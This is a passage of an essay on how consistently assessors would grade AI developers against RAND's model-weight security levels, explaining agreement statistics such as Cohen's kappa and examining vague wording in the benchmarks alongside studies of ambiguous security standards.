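# How consistently assessors judge loosely worded security recommendations, with RAND's model-weight security levels as the case

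## What agreement between assessors means and how it is measured

An assessor is a person or team that examines an organisation and decides whether it satisfies a list of security requirements. Inter-assessor reliability is the degree to which different assessors give the same grade to the same environment. Suppose two assessors read the same patching records at a company that develops AI models, and agree on every fact in them. Staff laptops install security updates within six days of release, and production servers take 25 days. The requirement calls for "frequent" updates. One assessor grades it met because the company patches on a steady schedule and never falls far behind. The other grades it unmet because the requirement's example for production systems is 21 days.

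The requirement comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), a US research organisation, set out how developers might protect their models from theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand. A system at SL1 should stop amateurs. SL2 adds professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and SL3 adds criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. A system at SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-level institutions. A system at SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions, which RAND thought nobody could yet achieve. Each level has a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures RAND estimates a system needs to reach that level,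 including every measure from the levels below.

RAND did not offer the benchmarks as a complete standard or a compliance regime. It said that judging which real systems conform to them is challenging and even controversial.

### Where disagreement enters

To grade a security measure, an assessor sets the scope, gathers evidence, reads the requirement, applies a threshold and assigns a grade. Two assessors can differ at any of these steps, and the wording of the requirement is only sometimes the cause.

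Assessors first need to agree on which systems to assess. RAND had five environments in mind: model training, research, internal deployment, the public interface through which customers query the model, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. An assessor who includes the research machines may find unpatched servers that a colleague who excludes them never looks at.

Assessors can also disagree because nobody checks every machine, so they may see different evidence. Suppose 5% of the laptops in a large fleet are overdue for an update, and two assessors both grade the requirement as unmet if they find a single overdue laptop. Each picks 20 laptops at random. The chance that a sample contains no overdue laptop is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The two assessors will therefore reach opposite grades about 46% of the time, even though they read the requirement identically and apply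 the same threshold.

Loose wording leads assessors to differ in how they read a recommendation and where they set the threshold for meeting it. They may count the days from when the vendor releases an update or from when the company's own engineers finish testing it, and they may disagree about whether 25 days counts as frequent. Even after settling both questions, they have to turn a mixed record into one grade. If laptops pass and servers narrowly miss, one assessor could choose "partly met" and the other "unmet".

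Studies of agreement often give all assessors the same evidence, which removes differences in how they would have collected it. El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, set out the rules that researchers followed in trials of a standard for assessing how organisations develop software. Assessors attended the same interviews, inspected the same documents, and rated each practice independently before meeting to settle a common rating. El Emam pointed out that this design tests the reliability of ratings but not of whole assessments, since two teams working separately would also collect different information. Researchers used it because interviewing everyone twice costs a lot more, and because people may learn from the first interview which answers the second team wants to hear. But a figure from assessors who shared their evidence probably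 overstates how well two separate visits would agree.

### Agreement does not guarantee a correct grade

Validity is the degree to which a grade reflects the actual security. Two assessors can agree on every grade and both be wrong. If they rely on the same patching dashboard, and it omits a server that nobody enrolled, they will both write "met" while the server remains unpatched. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio made the same point about people who sort text into categories, noting that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be mistaken.

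Reliability still matters for validity, because a lack of it points to a problem. Artstein and Poesio argued that when assessors contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. The second explanation is plausible for a word like "frequent", because there may be no correct grade for an interval of 25 days until somebody sets a number.

Even if assessors agree perfectly on whether a system meets one of RAND's benchmarks, their agreement does not show that the benchmark is valid, meaning that a system that meets it would stop the attackers in that level's definition. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. Their views on the top two levels ranged from the belief that SL3's measures would hold off every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

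It is also easy to increase agreement in ways that reduce validity. Assessors would give near-unanimous grades on a requirement that the company "has a written patching policy", but those grades would reveal very little about whether the servers were patched.

### Strictness and inconsistency

Some disagreement is predictable, as when a strict assessor consistently grades lower than her colleagues. It can also be erratic, as when an assessor judges a recommendation met in the morning and unmet in the afternoon on the same evidence. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) illustrated both with food inspectors, who may rate indistinguishable restaurants differently from one another and whose own decisions may vary from day to day.

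Medical examinations provide an unusually clean measurement of examiners' strictness. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency*, analysed a clinical examination for physicians in which two examiners watched the same candidate with the same patient and marked without conferring, so only the examiner differed between the two marks. The data covered 10,145 candidates, 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks. Using a statistical model, the researchers attributed about 87% of the variation in marks to candidates, 1% to examination stations and 12% to steady differences in examiners' strictness. When they adjusted the marks for strictness, 2.6% of candidates moved from fail to pass and 1.5% from pass to fail. The 12% excludes erratic marking, so it does not cover every source of disagreement between two examiners.

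Strictness is the easier problem to fix. McManus and colleagues suggested adjusting the marks or, preferably, pairing strict examiners with lenient ones. Both remedies depend on examiners having candidates in common. Examiners A and B can be compared if they have marked the same candidates, and A can be compared with C through B if B and C also share candidates, but two groups of examiners who never share a candidate cannot be placed on one scale. Likewise, if every AI developer hired its own assessor and no two assessors graded the same company, nobody could tell whether low grades reflected weak security or a strict assessor.

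How much an assessor's strictness matters depends on how the grades are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that when people score photographs, a rater who scores everything low does little harm if the aim is to rank the faces, but raters need to agree on the scores themselves if the aim is to select faces above a fixed score. Security levels work like the fixed score, so two assessors might rank ten developers in the same order and still disagree about which of them have reached SL3.

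### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the number of items to which both assessors give the same grade divided by the total number of items. Its weakness is that some agreement would occur even if the assessors graded without looking. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

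Here P<sub>o</sub> is the proportion of items on which the assessors agreed, and P<sub>e</sub> is the proportion on which they would be expected to agree by chance. P<sub>e</sub> is calculated by multiplying, for each grade, the share of items to which the first assessor gave it by the share to which the second did, then adding the results. The top of the fraction is the agreement the assessors achieved beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

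Two invented companies show why both statistics are needed. At each, assessors A and B grade the same 100 measures as met or unmet. The first company has most of its security in order:

| First company | B: met | B: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: met | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A: unmet | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The assessors agree on 84 measures, so P<sub>o</sub> is 0.84. Each of them grades 88% of the measures as met and 12% as unmet. Chance agreement is therefore 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.789, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.24.

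The second company meets about half the measures:

| Second company | B: met | B: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: met | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| A: unmet | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Agreement is again 84%, with the same eight disagreements in each direction. Chance agreement is now only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68.

The gap comes from how lopsided the grades are. At the first company, assessors who assigned their 88 "mets" and 12 "unmets" at random would agree 79% of the time. Looking at the evidence could add at most 21 percentage points, and it added five. At the second company, random grading would give 50% agreement, and the assessors gained 34 of the remaining 50 points. In a more lopsided example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of items belong in one category, so chance alone gives 90.5% agreement and an observed agreement of 90% is slightly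 worse than chance.

The same thing happens with real examiners. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses data on two veterinary ophthalmologists who each examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether the dogs were fit to breed. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because they both passed nearly every dog. When the researchers altered the data to make passes and fails about equal but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

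Some statisticians treat the low kappa as a defect of the statistic and use an adjusted version, twice the observed agreement minus one, which gives 0.68 for both invented companies. Critics reply that the adjusted figure describes an idealised, balanced set of cases that the assessors never faced. The low kappa does carry information, since B agreed with only four of the 12 "unmet" grades that A gave the first company. Kowalska and colleagues recommend calculating agreement separately for each grade, by doubling the number of items to which both assessors gave the grade and dividing by the total number of times the two assessors gave it. This gives 91% for "met" and 33% for "unmet" at the first company, and 84% for both grades at the second. Agreement on "unmet" should matter most to a developer that commissions an assessment to find its gaps.

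Kappa also barely shows whether one assessor is stricter than the other. If A had graded met and B unmet in all 16 disagreements at the first company, B would plainly be the stricter assessor. Yet kappa would rise slightly, to 0.29, and the difference in strictness would be visible only in the table.

For these reasons, a kappa is hard to interpret without the percentage agreement and the spread of grades, and kappas from studies with very different shares of "unmet" are not directly comparable. The labels that researchers attach to ranges of kappa, such as "fair" or "substantial", are conventions and do not solve this problem. Small samples make interpretation harder still. For the dogs' left eyes, the 95% confidence interval around 0.18 ran from −0.02 to 0.38. An interval for 100 measures at a single developer would need extra caution because the grades depend on one another. For example,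 one faulty inventory of servers could make a dozen grades wrong at once.

### Grades that come in order

Many assessments use more than two grades, such as met, partly met and unmet. Ordinary kappa counts a split between met and partly met as heavily as one between met and unmet. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that weights each disagreement by how far apart the grades are. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. On a three-grade scale, linear weights count a one-step disagreement as half of a two-step one, and quadratic weights count it as a quarter.

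Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, worked through a case in which two experts classified 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during labour as normal, suspicious or pathological. They agreed on 23 recordings, or 69.7%, and were one category apart on the other ten. Kappa was 0.55 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. Because the result depends so much on the weights, a weighted kappa means little unless they are known. The second expert was also consistently stricter, choosing the more serious category in all ten disagreements, and quadratic weights discount most of that difference.

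The right weights for disagreements depend on the consequences of each grade. El Emam wrote in 1998 that nobody had yet devised a fully satisfactory weighting scheme for process assessments. Security levels are particularly difficult if a developer must meet every measure to reach a level, because "partly met" then counts as a failure. Disagreement over whether a measure is "met" or "partly met" therefore affects whether the developer reaches the level, but disagreement between "partly met" and "unmet" does not. Both standard schemes give these two disagreements the same weight.

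For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the things scored rather than from the scorers or random error. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise calculating both an "absolute agreement" version and a "consistency" version, because a gap between them reveals steady differences in how strict the scorers are. The first version counts those differences as error, and the second ignores them.

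## What RAND's wording leaves to the assessor's judgment

Chapter 6 of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* has a summary table for each security level, with a short label for each measure, and Appendix B repeats the labels with fuller descriptions. An assessor who works only from the tables sees much vaguer requirements than one who also reads the appendix.

At SL3, for instance, the table lists "General increased capacity (compared with SL2)" for the security team. Assessors could disagree about how much capacity that means, but the appendix sets a minimum of two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. The percentage applies once a company has more than 480 employees, so a developer with 2,000 employees needs a security team of at least 100. The table also lists "Concrete experience with APTs" (advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who stay inside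 a network for a long time). The appendix defines this as having at least one person who has worked first-hand on state-level attacks, in offence or defence. At SL4, the minimum is ten such people.

Assessors can therefore remove some of the vagueness by agreeing to grade against the appendix, but much of it remains, and the appendix occasionally makes it worse. In the SL3 table, RAND calls for "effective honeypots", which are decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights, that trigger an alert when someone touches them. In the appendix, RAND explains the idea but adds that many experts believe honeypots are ineffective. An assessor who agrees with those experts could never grade the measure as met, however many decoys the developer set out.

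### Words of degree

Degree words such as "frequent" and "significant" imply a threshold without stating it. The least detailed example is the SL3 measure "Frequent compromise assessment", which means a search for signs that an intruder has already got in. The appendix repeats those three words and adds nothing. If a developer runs such a search every quarter, one assessor may consider that frequent for an expensive forensic exercise, while another, worried about how much a thief could copy in three months, may want it weekly.

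RAND's use of the word elsewhere doesn't help much to settle this. At SL3, guards sweep the premises for intruders "frequently (e.g., hourly)", while at SL5, staff inspect devices on the isolated network "frequently (e.g., weekly)". The meaning of "routinely" varies too, from monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices at SL3 to internal reviews at least once a year at SL1. The best clue is that RAND asks for "ongoing" compromise assessment at SL4, so at SL3 it presumably asks for something less than continuous, which could be anything from daily to yearly.

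Some descriptions replace one vague word for an amount with another. SL3 requires an outside team with "substantial funding" to test the developer's systems by attacking them, and the appendix explains that the team "receives significant funding to pull off complicated attacks". At SL4, the developer should spend a "nonnegligible portion" of its annual budget on information security.

Other degree words come with figures, but only as examples. The deadlines for software updates show how awkward this is:

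| Level | Degree word | Deadlines | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "Moderately frequent" | Two weeks, or a month where updating is difficult or risky | Stated as the requirement |
| SL2 | "Frequent" | 7 days for personal devices, 21 for production systems | Introduced by "e.g." |
| SL3 | "Very frequent" | 2 days for personal devices, 7 for production systems, for critical security updates | Introduced by "e.g." |

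The lowest level has the firmest deadlines. SL2 requires software to be kept "reasonably up to date" and gives example update times in parentheses. RAND introduced these times with "e.g." but also wrote that devices "must" install updates within them, so an assessor can reasonably read the 21 days as either a rule or an illustration. At SL3 the assessor also has to decide which updates are critical, or accept someone else's decision.

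RAND's example figures can contradict one another. One way to satisfy SL3's rules on access is to let researchers run any code they like on the weights, inside a secure environment that lets very little data out. RAND suggests limiting total output to, for example, less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. A few lines later, it suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. For a 1-terabyte model, a size some frontier models had already reached, 1% is 10 gigabytes a year. Under the quota, one researcher could take out 12 gigabytes a year, and 50 researchers could take out 600, or 60% of the model's size. An assessor who applies the percentage and one who applies the quota would give the same system opposite grades.

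The number of researchers allowed is also uncertain. The same passage gives 50 accounts as an example of a hard limit, but the access control rules allow up to 100 people to have output-limited access. A developer that gave 70 people this access would exceed the example limit but stay within the rules.

### Open lists

An indicative list gives examples but leaves open which of them are required and whether others would suffice. Many of RAND's lists end in "etc.", and often this is harmless. For example, SL4 bans digital devices near the weights, "including laptops, phones, USB sticks, etc.", and assessors will have little trouble deciding that a smartwatch counts.

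A recommendation is hard to assess when a list is its only definition. SL2 calls for "Stringent remote work policies", which the appendix describes as a ban on using work devices for personal activities, restrictions against sharing devices or credentials, a ban on connecting from unprotected Wi-Fi, "etc." A developer with exactly those three rules has everything on the list, but its policies may still not be stringent, because the "etc." implies that the list is incomplete.

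SL2's password rules leave unclear whether a developer may omit any of them. RAND calls them "example rules", and they include at least 60 bits of entropy (a measure of how hard a password is to guess) and a change of password every several months. A developer's passwords might be far stronger than 60 bits but never expire. An assessor who treats the examples as a checklist will grade the measure unmet or partly met, while one who asks whether the developer enforces strong passwords will grade it met.

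### Decisions left to the developer

At SL3, authorised users should reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying them difficult. RAND offers three ways to do this. In the first, users go through services that the security team has "reviewed and certified as difficult to abuse" for extracting the weights. The second is an environment with limited output. In the third, engineers work freely with the weights on a computer or network with no external connections, in a room where storage devices cannot be brought in or taken out. The security team may decide that some of these options are too weak or that others should be added.

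An assessor has to choose whether to check that the team made a decision or that the decision was right. Suppose the team has certified a service that returns one weight at a time. RAND warns that someone could rerun such code until they had every weight. An assessor who looks for a documented review and certificate will find both and grade the measure met, but one who examines the service will grade it unmet.

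This discretion begins at SL1, where the developer must control access to the weights, the codebase, the main data storage and other materials "designated as sensitive by the security team". A cautious team that designates many materials has more to protect, and more chances to fail, than a careless team that designates none.

Developers also influence the assessment when a measure applies only under some condition. SL2 calls for disabling guest accounts "whenever possible", and SL3 for enforcing security policies through code "whenever feasible". At SL4, new applications need a thorough security review "unless an important business need exists". To grade these, an assessor has to judge what the developer's engineers could have done and what its business requires, and the developer knows more about both. A deferential assessor will accept the explanation that disabling some accounts would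 break an important system, while a more sceptical one will ask why the developer hasn't replaced that system.

RAND qualifies SL4's measure on confidential computing with the words "when available". Confidential computing processes data inside a protected part of a chip, so that software elsewhere on the machine cannot read it. In mid-2024 RAND considered the technique for AI chips nascent and perhaps not ready for production. RAND also required protection against physical attacks, which the versions for AI chips then lacked. "Available" could therefore mean that a vendor sells the technology, or that a version exists that meets all of RAND's conditions. The right grade may also change from one year to the next, even if the measure and the company stay the same.

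### Equivalence to outside standards

Several measures refer to other documents. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 "or equivalent". NIST SP 800-171 is the US government's list of security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information, and it has its own assessment procedures. SL4 includes controls "commensurate with" the High standards of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. SL5 includes protection "equivalent to that required for" some of the government's most sensitive secrets.

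The standards RAND borrows contain long and fairly specific lists of requirements, which ought to help assessors agree. But RAND doesn't necessarily require a developer to have FedRAMP certification at SL4 or government accreditation at SL5. This is sensible if the aim is security and not paperwork, but it leaves the assessor to decide what counts as equivalent. For example, if a standard requires an escort for every visitor and the developer instead confines visitors to a lobby with cameras, the assessor has to decide whether that is as good.

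SL3 also requires any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive materials to have "security commensurate with that of the organization". To grade this, an assessor has to judge the security of other companies, which may include a giant cloud provider and a small maintenance firm, and every doubt about how to grade the developer comes up again for each one.

A security measure that borrows an outside standard leaves less to the assessor's judgment when it specifies a minimum level. SL3 requires a developer to reach at least the "Advanced" level of the Zero Trust Maturity Model, a scale from the US cybersecurity agency CISA for networks that check each request for access instead of trusting whoever is already inside. Assessors may still disagree about CISA's wording, but they know which level to look up.

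### Questions about what would happen

RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Assessors have to judge what counts as a layer, because RAND's definition says people must believe that each one would "remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined".

A developer might protect its weights with hardware login keys, a network that admits only approved devices, and a limit on how much data can leave the server. If the same administrator account controls both the login keys and the list of approved devices, an attacker who takes over that account defeats both at once, so the developer has only two layers. An assessor who never asks about the account will count three. The measure calls for testing each layer separately, which gives assessors something to examine, but a test can miss a way through.

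SL4's security team raises a similar problem. It should include a significant number of top experts "who can find novel globally influential zero-days", which are software flaws that the vendor and the wider security community don't yet know about. A record of past discoveries would be good evidence, but the assessor has to guess whether talented people who have spent their careers on defence could find such flaws.

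### Culture and priorities

A few measures concern how an organisation behaves when security conflicts with its other goals. At SL2 these measures are undemanding. They call for management that "publicly backs" a security mindset and employees who find it "very easy and blameless" to report a lost device. Assessors can verify management's backing from a speech or a memo, but their judgment of how easy reporting is depends on which employees they talk to.

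At SL4, RAND recommends that the security team hold a veto, "formally and in practice", over decisions about networks, products and the work environment that may undermine security. Assessors can easily check whether the developer has a formal rule, but it is harder to tell whether the veto works in practice. If the team has blocked nothing in the past year, product managers may know the rule and never propose anything dangerous, or security staff may expect to be punished for saying no. The record is the same in both cases, and two assessors who interview different people may hear different explanations for it.

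### Measures that leave little room

Some of RAND's recommendations leave little to the assessor's judgment. SL3 requires "802.1x authentication", a protocol that makes a device identify itself before it can join the network, and an assessor can inspect the settings to see whether it is on. SL3 also caps the number of people with each kind of access to the weights, which an assessor can check by counting the names on an access list. The caps are 100 people for access with limited output, 50 for direct access on an isolated network, and 20 for the ability to make copies.

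Even these measures leave some room for judgment. If the protocol isn't enabled on one old network socket in a meeting room, assessors may disagree about whether the measure is met. They may also disagree about whether to count system administrators who could add themselves to the access list. But these disputes are narrow, and it is usually clear what evidence or one-line rule would settle them, unlike disputes over "stringent" or "commensurate".

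The experts RAND consulted disagreed particularly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Assessors could agree on whether a developer stays under the caps but disagree about whether the caps are set at the right level.

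### Grading the list or the definition

RAND defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". It describes the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. It describes insiders as having fewer resources and less expertise but significant access.

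An assessor could judge whether a developer has reached SL3 by checking each measure on the list, or by asking whether the system would probably stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. The two approaches can give different answers. A developer with 300 employees and 20 security staff fails the SL3 measure on team size, which requires 24, but it might still stop a criminal gang if it keeps the weights on an isolated network that only a few people can use. Another developer could meet every measure and still run an interface with an undiscovered flaw that lets an insider extract the weights.

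RAND's guidance gives some support to an assessor who accepts substitutes for the listed measures. It says the best setup for a particular organisation may differ from the benchmark, and it distinguishes an organisation that "consistently falls short" of experts' expectations from one that achieves similar goals in a slightly different way. But it also describes the benchmark as the estimated minimum for the level, so an assessor who refuses a good substitute can cite the guidance too.

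Assessors who grade against the definition also face a problem, because RAND gives no percentage for "likely", and experiments have shown that people attach quite different probabilities to such words. RAND's closest figures are in its ratings of individual attack methods, where the lowest score means up to a 20% chance that a single operation succeeds. Those ratings mostly assume that the victim is an average technology company, so they don't establish how often a system at SL3 may fail.

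Whether a system meets the definition also depends on whether the assessor considers one attack or a year of them. Most readers would say that a system that stops nine attempts out of ten will "likely thwart" an attack. But if it faces ten independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so an assessor who considers the whole year would say it doesn't meet the definition. The wording is weaker still at SL5, where the system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations of the relevant kind. That sounds more like a test of the argument for the system than of the system itself.

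Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, uses RAND's numbered levels to say how well it should protect models with dangerous capabilities. A footnote explains that this refers to RAND's security goals and principles, not to the benchmarks with their concrete measures. The policy also defines a "Security Level 2+", whose additional measures "may include, for example", dedicated insider risk teams and background checks. Grading Google against RAND's benchmarks would therefore test something the company has not promised. Grading it against the goals is also hard, because the policy refers to controls "generally aligned" with RAND's levels. The raters in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already objected to that phrase in an earlier version as "a vague qualifier".

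### Why RAND left this room

RAND provided the benchmarks "for informational purposes only", to inform security teams' decisions and not to replace them, and it expected to correct the benchmarks over time. It did not intend them as a test, so it would be unfair to blame RAND for writing a poor one. Where it cited official standards that come with a formal assessment, it said it was referring only to the security measures. It called judging conformity "challenging and even controversial" because systems differ in their circumstances, experts disagree, and the field keeps changing.

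RAND also compared flexible and prescriptive frameworks. General frameworks, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. Organisations can then fit security to their needs, but they "can reach wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes. RAND thought this reasonable for companies mainly responsible for their own economic well-being, but a problem where a breach would affect society at large. Standards for narrower purposes, such as the US standard for encryption devices, can be more concrete because the systems they cover have more in common. The risk is that an organisation attends to the listed requirements and neglects its own weak points.

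RAND leaned toward prescriptive benchmarks without aiming to make them fully prescriptive, which I think explains their mix of firm and loose wording. A firm 21-day deadline for installing updates would be easy to grade, but it might force a developer to interrupt a long training run for an update that hardly matters. The phrase "reasonably up to date" avoids that by leaving the decision to someone who knows the situation.

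Disagreement among the experts may also have contributed to the loose wording. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and looked for reasonable compromises where their advice conflicted. The experts disagreed more about the higher levels than the lower ones. At SL3 they disagreed about details. Some wanted the whole level slightly stricter or slightly looser, and some wanted to add or remove a few measures. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were the ones likely to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. The experts also had a heated debate about limiting how much data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some considered this an extremely useful protection, while others thought it both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

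Assessors can disagree about whether a measure belongs in a benchmark and still agree on whether a developer meets it, provided the wording is clear. When the wording is loose, each assessor has to rely on their own view of how much security is enough, and the experts disagreed about that. This should affect grades most at the higher levels, although nobody has tested it by having several assessors grade the same developer.

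The pattern is similar in RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extended the five levels to the protection of research ideas and techniques. The experts again converged on the two lowest levels. Some with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections, such as soundproofing, were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. If assessors are divided in the same way, their grades on physical security may depend on their previous careers. The paper also kept much of the flexible wording, with checks that happen "periodically" and browser protections that "could include" items on a list.

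The loose wording matters more as other people use the levels for more formal purposes. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes its name and target from RAND's top level. In separate work, RAND has outlined compliance models for AI security, including government enforcement and certification of companies by an industry body.

### From grades on measures to a verdict on a level

A developer must meet every measure to reach a level, so small doubts about individual measures can lead to frequent disagreement about the level. Suppose 20 measures are loosely worded and the developer clearly meets all the others. Two assessors each have a 95% chance of grading any one of the 20 as met, independently of their other grades and of each other. The arithmetic is the same as for the samples of 20 laptops: each assessor awards the level about 36% of the time, and the two reach opposite verdicts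 about 46% of the time.

The same two assessors agree on any single measure 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) but would split on the level in almost half of all cases, so a report of 90% agreement on measures would be falsely reassuring. Kappa is a better warning here. It would be about zero, since assessors whose grades are independent agree only as often as chance predicts.

Independence is a strong assumption because real grades would almost certainly be correlated. The effect depends on the kind of correlation. In the table below, the average chance of "met" stays at 0.95, and only the way the grades are correlated changes.

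| Assumption about the 20 measures | Chance that an assessor awards the level | Chance that two assessors differ |
|---|---|---|
| All grades are independent | 36% | 46% |
| 18 measures are clearly met and 2 are toss-ups | 25% | 38% |
| Half of assessors are lenient (0.99 per measure) and half strict (0.91) | 48% | 50% |
| Each assessor gives all 20 measures the same grade | 95% | 10% |

When only a couple of measures are borderline, assessors agree on the other 18 and differ on the level somewhat less often. Consistent differences in strictness make them differ more often. Two random assessors from the mixed group differ half the time, and a lenient and a strict assessor differ about 72% of the time. The last row shows an extreme case, where an assessor's general impression of the company decides every grade. If two assessors also shared that impression, they would always agree, whether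 or not they were right.

The number of loose measures also affects how often assessors disagree. If the judgments are independent, disagreement peaks at 13 or 14 loose measures, where each assessor awards the level about half the time. With 50, each would award it only 8% of the time, and two assessors would differ in just 14% of cases because both would nearly always refuse it. A count of 50 is plausible, since the summary tables list a little over 100 measures for SL3, counting those from SL1 and SL2.

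Assessors may also use different rules for combining grades. RAND lists implementing all controls from lower levels as a measure in its own right, but it also says the benchmarks help organisations judge whether they "roughly meet the threshold" of a level. An assessor who takes "roughly" to allow one unmet measure out of the 20 would award the level about 74% of the time under independence. She and a colleague who allows none would reach different verdicts in about 57% of cases, even though both grade individual measures in the same way.

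## Studies of how readers interpret vague requirements

Vague wording would matter less if experienced readers tended to interpret it the same way. Nobody has tested this with RAND's measures, but researchers have studied how people read other security standards, a regulation on health records, and the probability words in climate reports. Participants mostly read a text without inspecting a company, so the results apply to how assessors interpret wording and set thresholds, but not to the other steps where they can differ.

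### Wording problems in standards that auditors already use

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues checked three American security standards line by line for requirements that could leave an organisation insecure even if it followed them exactly. The standards were IRS Publication 1075, which covers federal tax information, PCI DSS, which covers payment card data, and NERC CIP 007-6, which covers systems that run the electric grid. Unlike RAND's benchmarks, all three come with audits and penalties.

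Six researchers took part, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security. All six read the IRS standard, four read NERC's and three read PCI's. Each logged problems alone before seeing what the others had found, and the group kept a problem only if everyone who had read that standard agreed that it was one. They ended up with 148, which they sorted by cause:

| Cause of the problem | IRS | PCI | NERC | Total |
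|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the text would expose data | 37 | 7 | 1 | 45 |
| Nobody could enforce the requirement | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The text omits necessary instructions | 27 | 29 | 20 | 76 |
| Readers could interpret the text differently | 14 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 81 | 46 | 21 | 148 |

Only 24 problems, or 16%, are in the category for ambiguity, but the categories overlap in practice. Seven of NERC's 21 problems involve terms such as "when feasible" and "unnecessary", although the table lists none of them as ambiguous. Omissions can also make assessors disagree, because each has to fill in what the text leaves out. Ten of the PCI problems concern actions with no deadline. For example, the standard required companies to fix the weaknesses found by a penetration test (a simulated attack), but didn't specify how soon.

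The wording most similar to RAND's degree words is "significant change" in the IRS standard, which requires a review of access rules every three years or after such a change. The standard sets no threshold for significance, so a reviewer could decide that no change was ever significant. The 24 also leave out any vague phrase that the researchers thought harmless, because they were looking for security problems, not for words that two graders might interpret differently.

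The researchers agreed well with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two people, was 0.815 for the IRS standard and about 0.80 for the other two. *How to Hack Compliance*, their companion paper on methods, explains that this figure measures whether they agreed that a given requirement contained a security problem. It therefore does not show that experts interpret vague standards alike. Two researchers who both flag "significant change" count as agreeing, even if one would treat any new server as significant and the other only a merger.

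They had also compared findings at set points throughout the IRS standard, which would have taught them what the others were looking for. By the end, the six were closer to a calibrated team than to assessors working independently. Stevens and colleagues accepted that a different group might have found different problems.

They discarded 15 candidate problems from the IRS list. In 11 cases, a later section supplied the detail that a reader had thought was missing. Someone who reads RAND's summary tables without the appendix can make the same mistake. They dropped the other four, which all involved ambiguous passages, because they couldn't agree on them.

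Stevens and colleagues then asked four compliance experts to assess 49 of the problems. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, called ten plausible and rejected three. They confirmed 17 of 20 for the IRS and 18 of 20 for PCI, but only one of nine for NERC. The sole NERC expert had helped to write the standards and rated seven of the nine as plausible. PCI also had only one expert, so these figures mostly show whether experts agreed with the researchers and are weak evidence of whether experts agree with each other.

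Two experts from New York City's cyber command rejected the researchers' complaint that the IRS rule on background checks didn't specify which records to search. They said it is standard practice to gather records from the places where a person has lived or worked, but the rule doesn't require that. The experts had filled the gap with their own organisation's habits, and an assessor from a laxer office might fill it differently. The researchers had told the experts to imagine an organisation that followed the standard "as written and nothing else", and two of the four said they found this hard or impossible. Experienced assessors may read a vague requirement confidently because they apply an unwritten standard, which may differ from one assessor to another.

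All four experts had also seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, although NIST, the US standards institute, insisted that such programmes were never meant to be used that way. RAND's disclaimer that its benchmarks are not a compliance regime may have just as little effect on how people use them.

### Readers who disagree about what is unclear

Stevens and colleagues discarded whatever they couldn't agree on, whereas Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) measured disagreement in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*. They gave 17 graduate students on a privacy course 50 minutes to read 23 paragraphs of a US regulation on electronic health records. Nine of the students described themselves as technologists, and the researchers grouped the other eight, who leaned towards business or law, as policy analysts.

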